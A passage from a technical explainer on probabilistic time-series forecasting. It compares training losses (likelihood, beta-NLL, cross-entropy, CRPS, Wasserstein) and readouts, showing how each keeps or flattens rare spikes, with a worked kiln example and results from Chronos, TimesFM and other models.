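The half-brackets mean the optimiser treats the factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss just by shrinking it. The gradient on the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original likelihood, and $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error while the network still learns a variance. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point. In the sine example, this value cuts the imbalance from 800 to about 28, and the networks then fit the wave without trouble.

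The same problem appeared in ObjectSlide, a simulated physics task where the network predicts how an object will move after an agent acts. The root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the original likelihood, 0.0064 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.0068 with squared error. The network trained with the original likelihood had largely ignored a fraction of the data by predicting high uncertainty for it. Those points were the most important to get right, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. A forecaster could plausibly neglect rare, hard-to-learn peaks in the same way.

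β-NLL doesn't always match squared error on the mean. On 12 small regression datasets, squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12, β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ on seven and the original likelihood on five.

In later work, *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues also trace poor mean fits to gradients scaled by the predicted variance. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* notes that training also becomes unstable when the mean is almost exactly right for some points and the loss drives their variance towards zero. However, Cataldo (2026) reports in *Halo* that learning the spread improved point forecasts of electricity prices.

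### Distributions with room for two outcomes

The Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. For a miss of size $r$, its loss, apart from terms that don't depend on $r$, is

$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu s^2}\right)$$

where $s$ sets the width and a smaller $\nu$ gives heavier tails. The cost of a large miss now grows like a logarithm even if the width stays fixed, so the network doesn't have to see the outlier coming. With heavy enough tails, the centre for the faulty meter stays near 2 kW instead of 6.98 kW. For the same reason, the centre for the kiln stays near the four quiet hours, as the median does.

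Heavy tails can improve the likelihood while worsening the point forecast. On ObjectSlide, Seitzer and colleagues' Student-t network had a higher average log-likelihood than the network trained with β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$ (11.30 against 9.28), but also a larger root mean squared error (0.0155 against 0.0064).

Neither the Gaussian nor the Student-t can describe an hour in which the meter reads either 0 or 10 kW, because each has a single hump. A mixture can. It adds up several simple distributions with learned weights:

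$$p(y)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

For each of the kiln's hours, the network needs one narrow component near 0 kW with a weight of 0.8 and another near 10 kW with a weight of 0.2. Wang and colleagues describe networks with this kind of output as notoriously difficult to train, because they are numerically unstable and their components tend to collapse onto one another. Values that repeat exactly also cause trouble. A component centred on a reading of exactly zero can keep narrowing, so its density there grows without limit unless the designer sets a minimum width.

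Cross-entropy over bins does not require choosing a parametric family. The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a well-trained network assigns probability 0.8 to the bin for 0 kW, 0.2 to the bin for 10 kW and none to the bins between them. The same approach works for any number of possible outcomes. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, doubt that one parametric family can serve a model meant for arbitrary series.

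*On the benefits of maximum likelihood estimation for Regression and Forecasting* recommends training the network once on a flexible mixture likelihood, then choosing a readout that turns the predicted distribution into a point forecast suited to each error measure. For the kiln, the forecast is 2 kW under squared error and zero under absolute error, the same flat forecasts that networks trained directly on those losses would have produced.

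### The kiln's spike under different readouts

Suppose a recursive forecaster trained with cross-entropy has learned the kiln's firing pattern perfectly. The potter fires in exactly one of the five hours, so the model gives the first hour a 1 in 5 chance. If there is still no firing, the chance rises each hour to 1 in 4, 1 in 3, 1 in 2, and finally certainty. After a firing, the chance is zero for the rest of the afternoon.

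The forecaster samples a path one hour at a time, drawing each hour's value given the hours before it. Every path has exactly one full 10 kW spike, which is equally likely to fall in any of the five hours. For example, the chance that it falls in the third hour is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/5.

Averaging many such paths hour by hour gives 2 kW in every hour, and their hourly median is always zero. The forecaster had learned the shape of the afternoon exactly, but the readout removed it. Averaging the forecasts that a language model writes as text removes their peaks in the same way. Perez-Diaz and colleagues stress that the smoothness of such a line is mathematically correct.

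Taking the most probable value at each step avoids averaging, but it always puts the spike in hour four or five, even though the potter is just as likely to fire in hour one. In each of the first three hours, a quiet hour is more likely than a firing. After three quiet hours the odds are even, so the program's tie-breaking rule decides whether the spike comes in hour four. If it doesn't, a firing in hour five is certain.

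This readout is also fragile. If the potter skips one afternoon in five, the chance of a firing in hour five after four quiet hours is only 44 percent. The most likely value is then zero at every step, so the forecast has no spike, even though four afternoons in five have one.

### Why hourly odds are not enough

A direct forecaster trained on cross-entropy, with a separate set of bins for each hour, learns something less useful because its loss scores each hour separately. It correctly learns that each hour has a 20 percent chance of a firing, but nothing about how the hours depend on each other. If a user draws each hour separately from these odds, 33 percent of the resulting afternoons have no firing, 41 percent have one and 26 percent have two or more.

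The user could also use a single random draw for all five hours, so that each hour takes the same quantile of its distribution. The kiln then runs for the whole afternoon one time in five and otherwise stays cold, and the hourly odds are still exactly right. The table compares the readouts, with the direct forecaster in the last two rows.

| Readout | Forecast curve | Chance of exactly one full spike | Expected total squared error |
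|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each hour | 2 kW throughout | 0% | 80 |
| Median of each hour | 0 kW throughout | 0% | 100 |
| Path sampled step by step | one spike, any hour | 100% | 160 |
| Likeliest value at each step | one spike, hour 4 or 5 | 100% | 160 |
| Each hour sampled separately | none to five spikes | 41% | 160 |
| One shared draw for all hours | none or five spikes | 0% | 160 |

Squared error can't distinguish the realistic path from the unrealistic ones below it. The amplitude ratio doesn't help much either, because over many afternoons it is 1 for the sampled path and for both of the direct forecaster's readouts.

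Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that, for any continuous distributions at two or more future steps, there are different joint distributions that match them all but differ on events that depend on the path, such as the total over a week or the first time a machine's vibration passes a safety limit. The distributions at each step lack a copula, a rule that links the quantiles at different steps. A direct forecaster needs a copula from outside to produce paths.

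*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the link matters on real series. Across three pretrained forecasters and 14 tasks, it kept the sampled values at every step the same and changed only how they were joined into paths. Simple links estimated from the series' own past improved measures of dependence over time and between variables. The effect on an overall score for whole paths was smaller and varied with the method.

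Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change in *PathFM*, a model that generates complete future paths. They kept its values at each step but replaced its learned links between steps with a simple correlation estimated from the context, and the paths became significantly worse. But when they used the same method to build paths from the forecasts of TimesFM-3, a strong quantile forecaster, the overall path score was statistically indistinguishable from the best PathFM model's. A user with a good direct forecaster can therefore recover much of the structure, at least for series whose past behaviour reveals the links between steps.

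A simple correlation wouldn't be enough for the kiln, because it would only make a second firing less likely, whereas the kiln fires exactly once. A realistic spike requires a model of the joint distribution and a readout that samples from it. Cross-entropy helps by letting the model assign probability to both outcomes at each step, but it doesn't by itself provide the joint model or the sampling.

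### Squared error inside diffusion and flow matching

Training on squared error does not always flatten a model's output. Diffusion models train on it and produce some of the sharpest generated images. According to *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), training adds random noise to real data, and the network learns to predict that noise under a simple mean-squared loss.

Flow matching, a close relative, makes the resolution easiest to see. Yao and colleagues use it to forecast whole paths. Let $Y$ be a real future curve and $Z$ a curve of pure random noise. Training picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

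$$X_t=(1-t)Z+tY$$

The network takes the blend, the time and the context as input and predicts the velocity $Y-Z$, the direction from the noise to the real curve. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a forecast, the program starts from fresh noise at $t=0$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction until $t=1$.

Under squared error, the best prediction is always a mean. *Transition Flow Matching* (2026) states that the loss is lowest when the network predicts the average velocity over all the noise-and-data pairs that could have produced its input blend. For the kiln, the input at the start is pure noise, which gives no information about the firing hour. The average real curve is therefore 2 kW in every hour, and the predicted velocity points from the noise straight at that flat line. A single full-length step would land on that line whatever the noise,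 so the result would be useless as a finished forecast.

*The paradox of diffusion distillation* (2024) describes the same effect in images, where a large denoising step from heavy noise gives a blurry average of many plausible pictures. *Cold Diffusion* (2022) also reports blurry results when a network restores a badly degraded image in a single step.

With small steps, the average changes as the curve forms. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 kW, and halfway through, at $t=0.5$, the partly formed curve is 1, 4, 0, 2 and 1 kW. This blend most likely came from a firing in hour two, which now has a probability of 70 percent. The average real curve, given this blend, is 7.0 kW in hour two and at most 1.4 kW in any other hour. The next step raises hour two and shifts the other hours much less, which makes a firing in hour two even more likely. By the end, the curve has one full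 spike.

Every step still uses a conditional mean, but each successive step conditions on more of one particular future. The starting noise determines which future that is. In this symmetric example, a perfectly trained flow puts the spike in the hour with the highest starting noise. If each run starts from fresh noise, each hour gets the spike in a fifth of the runs.

*Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) gives the general result that, under mild conditions, following the average velocity from random starting points reproduces the distribution of the blends at every $t$, and so the distribution of real data at the end. *Learning the integral of a diffusion model* (2026) illustrates this with a noise cloud that separates into two humps, whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise. In practice, fewer than a hundred steps are often enough.

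Diffusion models that do add noise at each step are directly connected to the fixed-variance likelihood. *Graphically Structured Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that each step is typically a Gaussian whose spread the network doesn't learn, so training fits only its mean. A long chain of these Gaussians, each conditional on the last, can describe a kiln that is either on or off, which a single Gaussian can't do.

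The unavoidable part of the error also has a different effect. In a point forecaster, it appears as missing amplitude. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) bounds the distance between the generated distribution and the real one by

$$W_2\le K\,\big(L(\theta)-L^\star\big)^{1/2}$$

where $W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, $L(\theta)$ is the network's loss and $L^\star$ is the lowest loss that any network could reach. Only the excess counts. $L^\star$ itself can be large, since nobody can tell from pure noise where the spike will be, and it does no harm to the samples. The constant $K$ grows exponentially with how abruptly the velocity may change between neighbouring points. A series of sharp, separate alternatives needs such abrupt changes, so the guarantee is looser there.

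Some models need only one or two steps because they use distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate a trained one. In the simplest form, the first network runs its many small steps without adding noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one finished curve. The second network receives that starting noise as input and learns to predict the finished curve under squared error. Since each input has only one possible curve, the mean is that curve at full height. PathFM uses a more elaborate version to generate its paths in one or two network evaluations.

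Sampled paths can also keep their amplitude far into the future. Yao and colleagues forecast 135 simulated chaotic systems for 4,096 steps and measured how far the forecast states were from each system's long-run distribution. The distance was 0.25 for PathFM with ten steps, 0.41 for Chronos, which samples its tokens, and 9.69 for Chronos-2, which forecasts quantiles. All three were trained or fine-tuned for the task. Chronos-2 strayed much further from the systems' normal range than Chronos did, even though its percentage error at 512 steps ahead was lower, at 40 against 47. PathFM also had the lowest percentage error, at 34.5. The models differ in more than their losses and readouts, so these gaps don't measure the effect of either alone.

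### CRPS against likelihood

CRPS also scores a whole distribution and, like the likelihood, gives the best expected score to the true distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on either loss would produce the same distribution for each hour. The losses differ in how heavily they penalize errors, and the difference is large for rare peaks.

Suppose the kiln fires in one hour out of a hundred, with no warning, and a network predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing each hour. For a peak of height $h$ and a predicted chance $p$, CRPS is $h(1-p)^2$ when the peak occurs and $hp^2$ when it doesn't. The network's average CRPS is then 0.100 kW, about 1 percent worse than the best possible 0.099 kW. Its average negative log-likelihood is 0.092, about 65 percent worse than the best possible 0.056. If the network predicted no chance of firing, CRPS would hardly change,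 but the likelihood loss would be infinite.

CRPS therefore penalizes a network only slightly for leaving rare peaks out of its distribution, unless the peaks are very tall. Likelihood penalizes the omission heavily, but this also makes training sensitive to bad data. A single corrupted reading can add more to the loss than hundreds of ordinary hours if the network assigned it almost no probability.

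Quantile loss, a close relative of CRPS, can also miss unlikely peaks. If the highest trained level is 0.9, a peak with an 8 percent chance doesn't appear in the forecast. Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider it unreliable to extrapolate beyond the trained levels. Yao and colleagues add that even a few dozen quantiles give only a rough description of a distribution with several humps, which can pull forecasts back towards the middle.

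There is a trap in estimating CRPS from samples, too. With $m$ sampled values $X_1,\dots,X_m$, the obvious method averages the distances over all $m^2$ pairs, including each sample's zero distance from itself. That understates the spread, and the loss then rewards distributions that are too narrow. PathFM, which adds a CRPS term in its last stage of training, uses the corrected "fair" version:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j}|X_j-y|-\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}|X_i-X_j|$$

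For the kiln's five hours, a network trained on the uncorrected version with eight samples would learn a firing chance of about 16 percent instead of 20 percent. With two samples, it would learn a chance of zero, so its distribution would not contain the peak and no readout could recover it. The same estimate matters for weather models that train small ensembles of forecasts on CRPS.

For joint structure, what a loss scores matters more than its name. The table gives the expected value of four scores for the kiln's true joint distribution and for the two false ones with the same hourly odds. The energy score is CRPS with the distance between single values replaced by the distance between whole curves.

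| Joint distribution | CRPS summed over hours (kW) | Energy score (kW) | CRPS of the afternoon's highest reading (kW) | NLL of the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one firing | 8.0 | 5.66 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Hours independent | 8.0 | 6.13 | 1.07 | 2.50 |
| All five hours or none | 8.0 | 8.42 | 6.40 | infinite |

CRPS summed over the hours does not measure the difference, and neither does a likelihood summed over separate hourly distributions. The likelihood of the whole curve, which a recursive forecaster maximises step by step, distinguishes all three. The energy score ranks them correctly, but it scores independent hours only 8 percent worse than the truth, consistent with the small effects Choi and colleagues saw.

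The afternoon's highest reading is a better test, because the true distribution always predicts it exactly. Yao and colleagues include such tests in their benchmark for forecast paths. They apply CRPS to each path's total, its maximum and the first time it crosses a threshold. They also use the energy score and a variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of time steps.

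## Tests on artificial series with known randomness

A real series records only one outcome at each time, so the true conditional distribution stays unknown. If a kiln fires at three o'clock, for example, nobody can rerun the afternoon to find out how likely that was. In an artificial series, the experimenter sets the randomness and can compare each forecast with the best possible one.

### A series that jumps between 0 and 1

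Yu and colleagues built a series that stays at 1 for five steps, drops to 0 for five, and repeats. They then flipped each value to the other level with probability $p$. The series is regular at $p=0$, while at $p=0.5$ each value is an independent fair coin toss, so past values don't help predict future ones.

They gave these series to three pretrained models: the 2024 version of TimesFM (which they class as a squared-error model), Chronos-Bolt (quantile loss) and Chronos (cross-entropy). All three continued the regular series correctly. On the coin-toss series, the forecasts from TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt drifted towards the middle, while Chronos forecast only 0s and 1s.

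To measure the drift, Yu and colleagues used a regression score:

$$\text{regression score}=\min\big(|\hat y|,\;|1-\hat y|\big)$$

A forecast exactly on either level scores 0, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5. They raised $p$ in steps from 0 to 0.5 and repeated the test 100 times. The scores of TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt rose more than that of Chronos. The difference remained when they added random noise of 5 or 20 percent to every value and included a fourth model, Moirai, whose scores rose like those of TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt.

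Yu and colleagues plot the scores as curves without listing the values, but the scores of perfect forecasters are easy to work out. The table gives these scores for a forecaster that knows both the pattern and $p$.

| Readout of the true distribution | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.3 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| Most probable value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
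| Random sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row fits the drift of TimesFM, but the second fits Chronos-Bolt less well. If a value has a 70 percent chance of being 1, its median is 1, so a perfect median forecaster would keep making full-sized jumps until $p$ reached 0.5. Quantile loss alone therefore can't explain any drift below that point. A likely reason is that the model had to find the pattern in a noisy context. Where it failed, it would have given the two levels about equal probability.

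At $p=0.5$ every forecast between 0 and 1 has the same expected absolute error, and Yu and colleagues explain why a trained network ends up near the middle of that range. Suppose the true chance of a 0 is slightly off, at $\tfrac12+\delta$. The expected absolute error of a forecast $a$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}|Y-a|=\tfrac12+(2a-1)\,\delta$$

At $a=0.5$ the error is the same whatever the imbalance $\delta$ in the data, while at $a=0$ or $a=1$ even a small imbalance raises or lowers it. Training samples lean sometimes towards 0 and sometimes towards 1, so $a=0.5$ is the stable choice.

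The regression score measures whether a forecast uses values that the series can take, which is only part of keeping its shape. A flat line at 0 therefore gets a perfect score for every $p$, as does a forecast whose jumps all come at the wrong time.

### Which readout gave the 0s and 1s

In their appendix on this experiment, Yu and colleagues don't name the readout they used for Chronos, but they do show the probabilities behind its forecasts. On the coin-toss series, Chronos gave roughly equal probability to the bins for 0 and 1 and almost none to any other bin, even adjacent ones. Cross-entropy training had produced very nearly the correct distribution.

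The mean of that distribution is about 0.5. If Yu and colleagues had used it as the forecast, Chronos would have drawn the same flat line as TimesFM and scored just as poorly. They can't have used the mean, but the other options are hard to tell apart, because the mode, a random sample and the median of an odd number of samples would all give forecasts made of 0s and 1s. They describe cross-entropy as leading the forecast to the "mode", the most probable value, but when two bins are nearly tied, the mode depends on tiny differences in probability.

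An older experiment shows a cross-entropy network with the mean as its readout. Yeo (2017), in *Model-free prediction of noisy chaotic time series by Deep Learning*, used the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard test system whose rate of change depends on its own value some time earlier:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{0.2\,y(t-17)}{1+y(t-17)^{10}}-0.1\,y(t)$$

The artificial series consists of irregular waves that never quite repeat. Yeo added measurement noise with a standard deviation 30 percent of that of the waves, then trained a recurrent network to predict the probability that the next change would fall in each of a set of bins. The loss was cross-entropy plus a penalty on jagged distributions. Cross-entropy ignores the distance between bins, and the penalty partly makes up for this.

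The mean forecast for the next step was smooth. It followed the noise-free curve, which the network had never received, with a typical error of 22 percent of the noise's standard deviation. The predicted distribution still contained the noise, with a standard deviation 1.04 times the true one. Smoothing did no harm here because the noise came from the measurement, not the waves. The experiment also shows that a network trained on cross-entropy can still produce a smooth forecast if the user takes the mean.

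### What differs besides the loss

Chronos and Chronos-Bolt are a better pair to compare than most because they share a network design, are similar in size and were trained on similar data. But Chronos reads one binned value at a time and forecasts recursively, while the standard Chronos-Bolt reads continuous numbers in patches of 16 and forecasts many steps at once. Each of these differences could contribute to the result.

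The 0/1 pattern repeats every 10 steps, so Chronos-Bolt's successive 16-step patches start at five different points in the cycle. Yu and colleagues found in other tests that repetition is harder to detect when patches are out of step with the pattern. Chronos-Bolt could still forecast the regular series, but this misalignment may have made it lose the pattern sooner than Chronos when random flips were added.

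Yu and colleagues also credit the binned input with part of Chronos's ability to separate 0 and 1 from the neighbouring bins. They link it to "parroting" too, in which Chronos finds an earlier stretch that matches the latest values and copies what came next. On a chaotic series, it copied three different continuations from the same context. A model that copies from a series of 0s and 1s will forecast 0s and 1s even if it has learned nothing about their probabilities. The loss probably still affects parroting, since squared error would penalise copying whenever the continuation was uncertain.

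Recursion also helps Chronos keep jumps at full size, because once it has forecast a 1, that value becomes part of the context for the next step.

Yu and colleagues trained a new Chronos-Bolt with a patch size of 1 to make it more comparable with Chronos in their tests of the input, but it still differs from Chronos in its continuous input, direct forecasting and readout, as well as its loss. TimesFM is even less comparable, because its training data differ too. The 0/1 test is therefore good evidence that a model trained on cross-entropy can keep two possible outcomes apart, but it can't show how much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the loss.

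### When it is right to leave the spikes out

The tendency that helped Chronos on the 0/1 series can also make its forecasts worse. Yu and colleagues also tested a sine wave with rare spikes at random times, which they compare to a demand curve with a seasonal pattern and occasional chance events. Chronos sometimes forecast a spike, while Chronos-Bolt generally continued the smooth wave, which they considered the better forecast.

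In the test with injected outliers, similar stray spikes made Chronos's results vary more from run to run, although it did well on average when the outliers were few and small.

These stray spikes suggest that Chronos's forecast was sampled from its predicted distribution. If spikes are rare and unpredictable, neither the most probable value nor the median is a spike at any step, so a forecaster that knew the true probabilities would produce one only by sampling. Chronos may also have overestimated the chance of a spike, so this evidence is not conclusive.

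Leaving spikes out of a forecast can be the right choice. Suppose a spike of height 5 has a 2 percent chance at each step, with no warning. A forecast that leaves out all spikes has an expected squared error of 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 per step. A sampled path has 0.98, because a mistimed spike adds error both where it is forecast and where the real spike is missed. A shopkeeper who orders each day's stock from the forecast is better off with the smooth wave.

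Over 64 steps, however, the chance of at least one spike is 73 percent, and the smooth wave has none. An engineer deciding how much capacity to build would learn more from a set of sampled paths, even though nearly all their spikes occur at the wrong times.

### A thousand futures for each context

Green and colleagues measured how much accuracy a forecaster has to give up to produce a realistic spread. They used the Mackey–Glass system too, but added noise to the system itself instead of the measurements. Each random disturbance then affects everything that follows, so futures that start from the same context diverge.

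For each test context, they ran the simulation 1,000 times with fresh noise. The average of the runs approximates the conditional mean, and their spread gives the conditional variance. They used these runs to calculate the conditional uncertainty gap, which grew from 0.05 at 20 steps ahead to 0.87 at 200.

They scored the forecasts by squared error and by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. To compute $W_1$ at a given horizon, they pooled the forecasts from all contexts and compared them with the pooled outcomes. If both sets have the same number of values, $W_1$ is the average gap between the values when each set is sorted and the values are paired in order. For the kiln's five hours, a flat forecast of 2 kW has a $W_1$ of 3.2 kW, while a forecast with the full spike in the wrong hour has a $W_1$ of zero.

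Green and colleagues first took forecasts directly from the simulated futures, so that errors in a trained model couldn't affect the result. Forecasting the average of these futures gave the lowest squared error but too little spread, while picking a single future at random gave a realistic spread but a higher squared error. Even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, the user had to choose between the lowest squared error and a realistic spread, as their theorem implies.

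They then trained linear regressions, small neural networks and decision trees as point forecasters, along with normalizing flows, which are networks that learn a whole distribution. At 20 steps ahead, the models that did best on one score also did well on the other. At 200 steps, the lower a model's $W_1$, the higher its squared error.

In 84 percent of cases, moving from the model with the lowest squared error to the next one on the frontier reduced $W_1$ by a larger percentage than it raised the squared error.

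The amplitude rule may explain this. At 200 steps ahead, the best mean forecast has an amplitude ratio of 0.36. Stretching its deviations from the average by a constant factor until the ratio reaches 0.57 raises the squared error by only 5 percent, because the error changes very little near its minimum. The stretched forecast has much taller peaks but contains no new information about when they will come.

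### Direct and recursive forecasts from squared error

Green and colleagues used each point forecaster both directly and recursively. The direct versions clustered at the low-squared-error end of the frontier. The recursive versions more often produced forecasts with a realistic spread, particularly when the future was hard to predict. None of these point forecasters was trained on likelihood, so a forecast can keep its amplitude without likelihood training.

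Green and colleagues attribute this to how recursion carries variability forward. In the Mackey–Glass system, little is uncertain over a single step, so a network that predicts the mean of the next value comes close to the real one. A recursive forecaster feeds these predictions back in as inputs, and it can keep producing waves of nearly full size long after their timing has become unrelated to the real series. A direct forecaster predicting 200 steps ahead has to average over all the possible timings, so the waves cancel out.

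This only works for systems that oscillate even without noise. Suppose instead that a series moves halfway back to its average at every step, apart from random shocks. A recursive forecast then halves its distance from the average at each step, and a perfect direct forecast gives exactly the same values.

### Nine real benchmarks

Green and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine public datasets covering energy, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. They took seven series from each and forecast up to 200 steps ahead, which gave 12,600 combinations of series and horizon. For each one, they recorded which kind of forecast had the lowest squared error and which had the lowest $W_1$. The table shows how often each kind had the lowest value on each measure, as a share averaged over these datasets and the simulated system.

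| Forecast | Lowest squared error | Closest match to the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Direct point forecast | 60% | 6% |
| Recursive point forecast | 19% | 39% |
| Direct flow, mean | 19% | 2% |
| Direct flow, single sample | 0% | 49% |

Recursive flows make up the small remainder. The last two rows come from the same kind of network with a different readout. With sampling, the flows had the best spread about half the time instead of rarely, but they had the lowest squared error in none of the comparisons instead of a fifth.

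Green and colleagues then measured how much $W_1$ improves if a user accepts a squared error up to 5 percent above the minimum. Across the datasets, they report a median improvement of 17.3 percent. The improvement exceeded the rise in squared error in a median of only 30.6 percent of cases.

The 17.3 percent figure must apply only to cases where a suitable alternative existed. If half of all cases had improved by at least that much while staying within the 5 percent allowance, at least half would have counted as successes. Instead, in roughly seven cases out of ten, no model in this set offered a worthwhile improvement within that allowance.

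Adding larger and more recent networks to the pool made good trade-offs much more common. $W_1$ then improved by more than 5 percent in 67 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The median improvements ranged from 8.8 to 17.1 percent.

The main test probably exaggerates the uncertainty because the models received only the last 20 values of each series, less than a day of hourly electricity use. A model with a longer context could have seen the same hour on previous days and predicted some of the variation that these models had to treat as random.

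### One Chronos, two readouts

The check on Chronos avoids this problem, because Green and colleagues gave it 512 past values and asked for at most 50 future ones. They tested three model sizes without retraining and drew 100 sample paths for each context. They also varied the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely values more or less common in the samples.

Individual paths had a more realistic spread than averages of several paths, but a higher squared error. With the 5 percent allowance, the median improvement in $W_1$ ranged from 8 to 25 percent across the nine datasets. The share of worthwhile trade-offs ranged from 32 percent for exchange rates to 92 percent for Beijing air quality.

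This check is cleaner evidence about readout than the 0/1 test. Chronos keeps the same weights, binned input and cross-entropy training, yet its forecasts become flatter when the user averages the paths. The check can't isolate the effect of the loss, since it includes no version of Chronos trained on squared error.

### A realistic spread with badly timed peaks

$W_1$ ignores the order of the values. Green and colleagues showed this by shuffling the time steps of a simulated future. The shuffled series had nearly as good a $W_1$ as an intact one, although its waves were gone. They warn that a good match to the overall spread doesn't mean that a forecast is calibrated or that its path is realistic.

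A model could also improve its $W_1$ just by widening its predicted distributions. Green and colleagues checked the probabilistic forecasts on five datasets and found this for exchange rates, where the 80 percent intervals of the chosen forecasts were typically 26 percent wider. The typical width hardly changed on the other four datasets.

Green and colleagues also repeated the 5 percent analysis with four measures that compare the shape or order of whole paths. One of them, dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses the time axis to line up two curves before measuring the gap between them. The median improvements fell to between 7 and 11 percent, and the share of cases with a worthwhile trade fell to between 4 and 19 percent. Accepting extra squared error therefore improved the overall spread of values more than it improved the paths themselves. They recommend keeping squared error as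 the main criterion and using $W_1$ only to choose among models nearly tied on it.

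## Retraining the same network with a different loss

Green and colleagues kept Chronos fixed and changed the readout. Another experiment is to keep the network and data fixed and change only the training loss. Researchers have run versions of this experiment with ordered bins, learned spreads, CRPS and losses designed for peaks, but many measured only average error, and several changed something else along with the loss.

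### Putting the bins back in order

Plain cross-entropy does not depend on how far the misplaced probability lies from the outcome. If the kiln fires and the load falls in the 10 kW bin, a forecaster that gave that bin a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, wherever it put the other 0.7.

Ordinal cross-entropy asks a yes-or-no question at each boundary between bins: is the outcome above it or not? With $F(k)$ as the predicted probability of bin $k$ or any lower bin, and $K$ bins in total, the loss is

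$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\mathbf 1\{y\le k\}\log F(k)+\mathbf 1\{y>k\}\log\big(1-F(k)\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ now stands for the number of the outcome's bin. Suppose the workshop's readings fall into eleven bins, one for each whole kilowatt from 0 to 10. If the remaining 0.7 was on 2 kW, the forecaster was wrong about eight boundaries and the loss is 8 × 1.20, or 9.6. If it was on 0 kW, the forecaster was wrong about all ten and the loss is 12.0.

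Cross-entropy and ordinal cross-entropy can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. *Beyond MSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three ordered bins whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first forecast is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Cross-entropy is lower for the second (1.03 against 1.19 in natural logarithms), although that forecast puts half its probability in the bin farthest from the most likely one. Ordinal cross-entropy is lower for the first (1.40 against 1.53).

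Each yes-or-no term has its lowest expected value when the forecast probability equals the true probability, so the true distribution is still the best forecast. CRPS works the same way, but with a squared penalty at each boundary instead of a logarithmic one.

A Wasserstein loss also takes distance into account, by measuring how far the predicted probability must move to reach the outcome. In the kiln example, the loss is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 kW if the misplaced probability was on 2 kW, and 0.7 × 10 = 7 kW if it was on 0 kW. This loss is the first term of the CRPS formula, $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$, without the second term, which subtracts half the spread.

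With that term missing, the expected loss is a weighted average of the expected absolute errors of the individual bins, and the network minimizes it by putting all its probability on the median. For a kiln with a 20 percent chance of firing, the true distribution has an expected loss of 3.2 kW and a forecast of 0 kW with certainty has an expected loss of 2 kW, so a network trained this way would predict that the kiln never fires.

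### Chronos with a Wasserstein loss

In *Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss*, Chernov (2024) trained the small version of Chronos for 1,000 further steps on each of 22 datasets that the model had not seen before, once with cross-entropy and once with the Wasserstein loss. Both runs used the same network, bins and starting weights.

The Wasserstein version had a lower scaled absolute error on 19 of the 22 datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. This measure scores the median forecast, which is what the Wasserstein loss trains. On weighted quantile loss, which scores the predicted distribution, the Wasserstein version did worse on 18 datasets.

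| Dataset | Scaled absolute error, cross-entropy → Wasserstein | Weighted quantile loss, cross-entropy → Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts sales | 0.815 → 0.796 | 0.899 → 1.000 |
| M5 retail sales | 0.925 → 0.900 | 0.582 → 0.698 |
| FRED-MD economic series | 0.615 → 0.557 | 0.022 → 0.067 |

Most months in the car parts dataset have no sales, and a forecast of zero at all nine quantile levels scores exactly 1.000. The retrained model had therefore probably stopped predicting sales even at its 0.9 quantile, yet its median forecast improved.

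The Wasserstein version did better on 55 of the 107 economic series and the cross-entropy version on 52, yet the Wasserstein version's overall quantile loss was three times as high. Chernov explains that its distributions were much narrower, so its misses increased the loss far more.

Chernov's results are good evidence that the loss alone can change what a network learns about rare events, although Chernov did not measure peaks directly. They also show that training on a predicted distribution doesn't guarantee that the distribution keeps its peaks.

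### Ordinal cross-entropy on a linear forecaster

Wang, Shi and colleagues started from DLinear, a simple model that splits a series into a smooth trend and a remainder and forecasts each with a linear map. DLinear normally trains on squared error. Their version, OCE-TS, turns the output for each step into probabilities over about a hundred value bins and trains on ordinal cross-entropy. Its forecast is the mean of that distribution.

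OCE-TS had the lower squared error in 23 of 28 comparisons, which covered seven public datasets at four horizons each. On weather data at 96 steps ahead, for example, its error was 0.107 against 0.176. On ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, its error was lower at 96 steps but higher at the three longer horizons, with 0.547 against 0.472 at 720 steps.

The evaluation used only squared and absolute error, so the results don't show whether peaks became taller. With the mean as its forecast, OCE-TS would predict 2 kW for the kiln in all five hours, even if it had learned the hourly probabilities perfectly.

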